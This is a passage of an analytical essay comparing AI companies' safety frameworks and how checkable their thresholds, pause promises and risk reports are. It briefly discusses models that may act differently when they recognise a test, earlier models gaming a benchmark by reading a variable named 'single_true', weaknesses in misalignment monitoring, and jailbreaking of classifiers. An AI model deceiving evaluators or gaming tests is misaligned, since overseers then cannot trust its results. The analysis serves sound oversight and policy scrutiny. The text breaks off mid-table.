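The 1-in-20 limit is plausibly connected to harm, because a model that refuses dangerous questions is less useful to someone making a weapon. xAI built the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But the limit is an average, and an attacker can use any answers the model does give. If each attempt at a question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the model instead always refused nineteen of twenty questions and always answered the other, the risk would depend on what that question was. The clause also doesn't specify whether the limit applies when someone is trying to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards.

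Outsiders cannot rerun the test because it is internal. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted soon after the framework appeared, points out that xAI did not disclose whether it had met the limit.

MASK is a weaker proxy. The test compares a model's answer to a neutrally asked question with its answer to the same question under pressure to lie. xAI based its only numerical limit for loss of control on the result. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes a good argument that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model may lie on MASK because the prompt pushes it to, which makes it unreliable but doesn't show that it has aims of its own. A model that did have such aims could answer honestly throughout if it recognised the test. xAI acknowledged this second problem in its framework, warning that a system may behave differently if it can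 recognise a test.

Even if MASK were a good measure, the limit would be very loose, because a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Another objection in the critique is that xAI treated agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software largely by itself, as outside the limit, although the clause contains no such exception. Later results are harder to compare with the original limit because xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using a modified version of MASK.

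Both of xAI's limits applied to the release of a model, and one used a test that outsiders could run. Most companies had published nothing so easy to check. xAI could have improved on this approach by setting a stricter limit on a more relevant test and reporting the result.

xAI went the other way. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. It refers to "risk tiers" for four kinds of danger without stating where any tier begins. Some of its procedural promises are firmer, including a full risk assessment at least once a year and evaluations before any public release. xAI also "will only proceed" if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That is a stronger verb than "may", but with the numbers gone, xAI alone decides what "acceptable" means.

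The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's framework a D in July 2026, and one reviewer called the framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute graded the August 2025 text, although xAI (2025) had issued a newer version on 31 December.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company derives them by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the capabilities each would require. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, covers misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI research and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute. This version also distinguishes severe harm from significant but lesser harm, but defines neither in detail.

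The missing definitions matter because the levels depend on them. In version 3.0, quoted by METR, a model reached the first weapons level if it gave "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that added expected harm "at severe scale". To apply this test, an evaluator would need to know the scenarios and the scale. The previous version was more concrete, referring to dual-use scientific protocols and self-replicating agents.

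Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 had loosened other promises. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind stated that a safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated". Version 3.0 changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to tell who approved a release, and began to allow comparisons with competitors' models when deciding whether an increase in risk is acceptable.

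Security is the strongest part of Google DeepMind's framework. The company ties its capability levels to a scale published by the research organisation RAND for rating protection against theft, and it explains its choices. It was one of only two companies to score above zero for a quantitative security threshold.

Google's most public dispute over the Seoul pledge was about the timing of a model card. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published the model card in April. That August, a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through safety checks. The pledge does not settle the dispute, because it requires public transparency about how a company carries out its commitments but sets no deadline for publishing a model's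 test results. It also has no exemption for experimental releases, so the label is a weak defence for a model that the public could already use.

The Seoul signatories promised to explain publicly why their approaches changed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording in Google DeepMind's or xAI's framework. If they are right, both companies fell short of that promise, and anyone can check this by reading the old and new versions. Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause.

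### Meta's new framework and the promise to stop

Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta had described, so a model might stay below that level if another tool could do the same job. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta with a clear promise to stop development at the critical level, but criticised the "uniquely enable" test.

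In April 2026, Meta replaced the text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control as a third area. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework alongside a safety report for a new model, Muse Spark. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the new text treats a model as critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. This threshold is lower than unique enablement, so the rule is stricter. Meta still uses the older test for deployment, where a model is critical if it would uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Neither test comes with a measure, such as how large a contribution must be to count as substantial.

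The institute's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of threats and raised the company from sixth place to fourth overall. They also objected that Meta's framework does not disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment.

They were more worried about the promise to stop. According to the institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies argue that if one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. But when every company judges its own conduct by what the others do, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The Seoul pledge contains no exception for what competitors do. Its signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep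 the risk below their own thresholds.

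## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic was the first company to promise to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level of capability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 without having paused under it.

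Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy and publishes a log of the changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, tests at fixed intervals, promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; no prespecified tests or fixed safety buffer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one |
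| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard, which no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; new risk reports and safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a reminder that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews |
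| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; fewer staff entitled to see unredacted risk reports |

### How the pause worked on paper

Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions they required. Claude 2, the company's best model in 2023, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. The misuse threshold depended on the word "substantially", without the kind of number and task list that defined the autonomy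 threshold.

The procedure had five steps:

1. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements made after training.
2. It would design the tests to give an early warning, at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger.
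3. If a model triggered a test and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
4. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. It could resume after replacing a test that proved too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
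5. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that no model could cross the danger line between tests. A model that almost triggered one test would be a factor of six below the line. By the next test it would have grown fourfold and would still be a factor of 1.5 below (6 ÷ 4).

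This worked only if Anthropic could reliably tell how far a test result was from real danger, and it could not. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) includes a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, which lists four lapses. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, and had run other tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not support a confident prediction.

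The three-day delay did no obvious harm, but Anthropic could identify it as a lapse only because the policy specified an interval. Outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic told them. The company then extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, explaining that the shorter schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic had still relaxed two requirements after missing them.

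### The trigger that fired

Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was well below each danger threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that rule. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use them. The baseline was what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

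In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having found that the model crossed the threshold. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after running a large randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

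The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screened conversations for help with weapons. Anthropic also allowed exemptions for vetted users, rewarded outsiders who found ways around the safeguards, and limited how quickly data could leave its network to make a model's weights harder to steal. The security standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by state hacking programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

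The standard also did not require protection against employees who had regular access to the weights or could request it, an exclusion Anthropic added on 14 May, the same month it had to meet the standard. The company reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the classifiers than by stealing weights. This is plausible, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it weakens any claim that Anthropic was bound by it. Karnofsky adds that staff disagreed about whether the original goal had included stopping sophisticated insiders.

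The episode tested only part of the mechanism, because Anthropic had the new protections ready and could upgrade without pausing. Even if it had not been ready, version 2.2 would first have let its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve temporary measures offering the same assurance. Withdrawing a model or deleting its weights came only after that, and Anthropic expected to need such steps "rarely".

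Still, a written rule led Anthropic to take burdensome action on the basis of uncertainty alone. Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He has a stake in the matter, but he was also arguing for replacing much of that policy. The protections were, however, less complete than Anthropic had believed. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, as a security blogger reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

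### What version 3.0 removed

The next level of security would have been much harder to reach. Version 2.2 set two higher thresholds, one for models that could substantially strengthen a state's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic expected models that crossed either threshold to need security strong enough to stop governments from stealing them. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

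Anthropic was also struggling to assess a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy.

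Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons by itself. It now lists protection against theft by governments among its recommendations for the industry, and states that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

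Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have passed its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

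Anthropic has replaced its old requirements for future models with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as "not hard commitments" but public goals that it will grade itself on. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic announced the projects, but not whether the projects are likely to stop a government from stealing a model.

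### What became easier and harder to test

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if a model needs stronger security than the company has | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Lower |
| Theft by governments | Stronger security required before the highest AI research threshold | Recommendation to the industry | Lower |
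| Future safeguards | Mandatory, but mostly undefined | Specific goals, but not binding | Mixed |
| Overall risk | Summaries of test and safeguard reports at deployment | A risk report every three to six months | Higher |
| Models used only inside the company | No regular public report | Included if they pose significantly greater risks | Higher |
| Outside judgement of substance | Expert input, with no duty to publish it | A public review in some cases | Higher |

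The new reporting duties are among the more precise promises any developer has made. A risk report must describe Anthropic's tests and safeguards, estimate the danger that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. Each report covers the company's models up to a certain date, and Anthropic must publish it within 30 days of that date. The second report covered models up to 15 July 2026 and came out on 14 August, the last day allowed. It was also published within six months of the duty taking effect.

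One danger threshold has become more specific too. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The team's weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Version 3.0 had referred only to "significantly" helping such teams. But Version 3.4 still names no test or score that would show when a model can replace the specialist, and it contains no cyberattack threshold.

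Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review applies automatically only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Trust decides whether the omissions are serious enough. Since version 3.2, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, though that review may be private.

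Once a review takes place, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see an almost unredacted report, and the company cannot stop them from criticising it as long as they protect confidential information. SaferAI had scored all twelve company frameworks zero on letting outside evaluators write without interference. Version 3.4 comes much closer to that standard.

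### The AI research threshold in numbers

The threshold for automated AI research determines whether outside review is mandatory and whether the promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will treat a model as having reached the threshold in either of two cases.

In the first, Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. For example, if the employees cost $200 million a year, models that could do all their work for up to $1 billion a year would qualify. A model that could replace only 95% of them would not qualify, however cheap it was.

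In the second, AI progress has become twice as fast, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power for training triples and better methods make that computing three times as effective, for a ninefold effective increase. Two years at that rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

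Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily cross the threshold, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. Anthropic also would not count AI that only prevented a slowdown, such as tools that kept progress at a ninefold annual increase when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold. It argues that the threshold is meant to identify the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady rate of progress gives no strong reason to expect this. That fits the stated purpose, but it means AI could be responsible for most of the progress without triggering this part of the rule.

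The threshold is less measurable than its numbers make it look. Version 2.2 used a fixed comparison, the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic roughly estimated as a 35-fold effective increase each year. Doubling that rate meant about a 1,000-fold increase in one year. The current version instead compares the rate with both the one Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. Its ninefold figure is only an example. The policy does not give either comparison rate or say how to measure "aggregate capabilities".

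An outsider could track published estimates of training compute and model performance, but could not tell how fast progress would have been without AI. A reviewer inside the company could compare the cost of models and staff, and perhaps check whether the models could do the staff's work. Anthropic would still make the final determination.

Anthropic's evidence has been thin so far. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had based its finding about its models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its best task-based tests were saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

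Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Under version 2.2, which had such a threshold, Anthropic was to begin testing for its AI research thresholds once a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. An outsider with access to the model could run such tasks and time human experts on them. Version 3.4 has no equivalent threshold.

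### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing, as other developers do, that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of development. It says it would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky adds that a pause would not necessarily alert the world to a model's danger. The evidence may remain ambiguous for a long time, as it did after the ASL-3 activation, and a company that paused on such evidence might appear to be raising a false alarm.

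He also argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "enormous" pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He saw the process firsthand, and his objection is a serious one for any promise to pause when the company that made it also judges the tests. Removing the requirement to pause is one way to address it. Another would have been to have someone with no stake in the result judge the tests, which would have been difficult in 2026 but is what Anthropic recommends for the industry in the long run.

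Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The second claim fits version 2.2 better than version 1.0. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state bringing the world close to catastrophe. It also said that the fact that other companies' models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

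Critics say that people relied on the stronger reading. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who dismissed an earlier critic by saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the change, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Private conversations are hard to verify, but the critics' case does not depend on them, because the policy itself contained the phrase "we commit to pause".

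Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the rule simply because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before a model made it unavoidable. He worried mainly that other companies would find it easier to refuse burdensome commitments, and that people would have less reason to believe Anthropic's next ones.

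Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, reached a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), though their first reaction was negative. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release would now attract less scrutiny. They suggested promises that would be easier to keep and that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing highly capable models.

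The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is fair if a promise includes what a company leads others to expect. Anthropic followed the policy's own procedure for revising it, and there is no public evidence that it should have paused before February 2026. But it withdrew the commitment when keeping it might soon have become expensive. The change is harder to defend because version 2.2 presented the policy as helping to satisfy the Seoul pledge, which has no exception for a company whose competitors are careless.

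The policy never set a penalty for breaking it, so the harm to Anthropic has been to its reputation. Williams and Freund report that the change made some people lose trust in the company's commitments, and they expect it to regain that trust only if it follows through on the new policy.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

If Karnofsky is right that the promise to pause distorted Anthropic's judgement, the company's reports should have become more candid after it dropped the promise, and there is some evidence that they did. The August 2026 report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in the classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the document had proved his scepticism about such reports wrong. But Anthropic had begun to publish this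 kind of assessment before it dropped the promise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 with an independent review by METR. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

METR's later reviews show why outside access matters. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,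 and that its readers therefore could not check, led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic does not have to change its plans after an unfavourable review. METR can tell the public that a risk is unacceptable, but under version 3.4 Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to continue. If they justify continuing largely by citing the risks other developers create, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

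## OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI kept its written instruction to halt work on its most dangerous models after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the level of danger at which that instruction applies. It released the model two days later. Whether OpenAI violated the instruction depends on the instruction's exact wording.

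The rule appears in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which replaced a beta version from December 2023. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the version 2 thresholds to rate GPT-6 Astra.

### Three dangers and two levels

OpenAI tracks three capabilities under the framework: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It chose them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

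| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
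| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Only the Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a number. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a new generation of models every four weeks. At that rate, developers would produce roughly three generations in three months, before anyone could call the pace sustained. OpenAI intends the "superhuman" test to give an earlier warning, but that test has no numerical threshold.

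The beta had a more mechanical rule. OpenAI (2023) scored models as low, medium, high or critical, and scored them again with their safeguards switched on. It could deploy a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI dropped the second score in Version 2, calling the method flawed. That criticism is fair, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score low until someone finds a way around the refusals. But OpenAI replaced the score with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and did not say how much risk could remain.

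In Version 2, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, which also includes a model's ability to copy itself, deliberately underperform on tests or undermine its safeguards.

### What each level requires

| When it applies | What the framework prescribes | Wording |
|---|---|---|
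| High, all three capabilities | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | "Require" |
| High, weapons and cyberattacks | Safeguards against misuse for outside release | "Require" |
| High, cyberattacks | Safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | "Require" |
| Critical, all three capabilities | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | "Halt" |
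| Critical, all three capabilities | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development | "Require" |
| High or Critical, any capability | A report on safeguards against misalignment | "Potential response" |
| Choosing safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, limits on who has access, and other examples | "Potential" |
| Major releases | Publication of test results, with redactions where necessary | "Will" |
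| Releases that OpenAI thinks need deeper tests | Evaluation by outsiders, "when available and feasible" | "Will", with conditions |
| Reviews by OpenAI's internal advisers | Opinions from independent experts | "May" |

The halt on development is the strongest instruction in the framework, but OpenAI can lift it once it has "specified" the safeguards for the Critical standard, even if it has not built them. A separate clause requires working safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to write the standard and then meet it.

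Version 2 of the framework describes security controls for High models in some detail, including encryption, strict access limits and audits by outside firms. It sets no standard for Critical models. OpenAI wrote only that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Even the High standard leaves a lot open. The appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says the list is illustrative. Soon after version 2 appeared, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 clearly better than the beta, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. That criticism is right about the safeguards but too harsh about the framework as a whole, because an auditor could establish whether OpenAI published its test results and whether it released a High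 model without writing a report on its safeguards.

### Who makes the decision

The decision on a release goes through several steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have become more dangerous.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
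3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests. It can use its judgement as well as the scores.
4. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards.
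6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision.

The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members and its chair, and can make a decision without the group. The framework says that the group cannot "filibuster". The board is above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The board "may" reverse a decision, but the framework does not say when it should.

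OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. An auditor could use those records to check whether the group had reviewed a model. It would be much harder to show that the chief executive had accepted too much risk, because the framework sets no limit.

### If a competitor is less careful

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

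The duty to announce a change is testable, which makes this clause better than a general promise to take competitors into account. The clause also prevents one kind of race. If two companies followed it, neither could use the other as a reason to keep cutting safeguards, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a third company with almost no safeguards would give both a reason to cut theirs to just above its level. The condition about overall risk offers little protection in that case, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second may add little risk.

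Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because similar models were already available, even if OpenAI never invoked the clause. OpenAI's public statements about GPT-6 Astra do not mention lowering any requirement because of a competitor.

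### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
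|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers; for cyberattacks and biology, the top two repeat the High and Critical thresholds |
| Other risks | AI self-improvement | Harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes self-improvement |
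| Highest level | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No explicit halt; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Careless competitors | OpenAI could lower its safeguards | No such clause |
| Changes | A review at least once a year | A review at least once a year, and a public record of material changes within 30 days |

The new document covers smaller disasters and again addresses manipulation, although OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory and has not set tiers for it. Its rules for recording changes are also easier to check.

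But OpenAI left the halt out of the newer document, which it names as its framework under California law. Breaching the published framework is one of several grounds for a fine under SB 53. The newer document prohibits releasing a model with unacceptable risks, but it doesn't require OpenAI to stop developing one. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, which might help someone argue that the halt is part of the framework too.

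### The ratings so far

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on them. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. In March, it extended the same approach to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

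OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. The biology tests are the clearest example of how OpenAI uses scores.

| Test for High capability in biology | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
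| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Most of these thresholds are set at the score that only about one in five experts exceeded. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the third test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, and it passed the threshold only because the refusals received full credit. OpenAI concluded that three of the four results pointed to High and applied the rating as a precaution, but the framework would have allowed the Safety Advisory Group to reach a different conclusion from the same scores.

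OpenAI had less evidence for its judgment on the Critical threshold in biology. It was replacing two of its three tests with three new ones, and it said that setting thresholds for the new tests was difficult. Astra scored below all of the new thresholds. One of the retired tests was flawed because some earlier versions of the model inferred how many correct answers each question had from a variable named "single_true".

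The Critical rating in cybersecurity rested more on expert judgement. Expert staff at OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The staff then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

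The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's threshold for a Critical rating refers to "hardened" systems, without "fully", so Astra could meet it even if Irregular's finding is correct. OpenAI chose the Critical rating, although it could have used Irregular's result to argue for a High rating, which would have required less of OpenAI.

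### What OpenAI did in August 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, was also on hold. Some training and testing had continued because it met the new requirements. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they established within 30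 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

| What the framework prescribes | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
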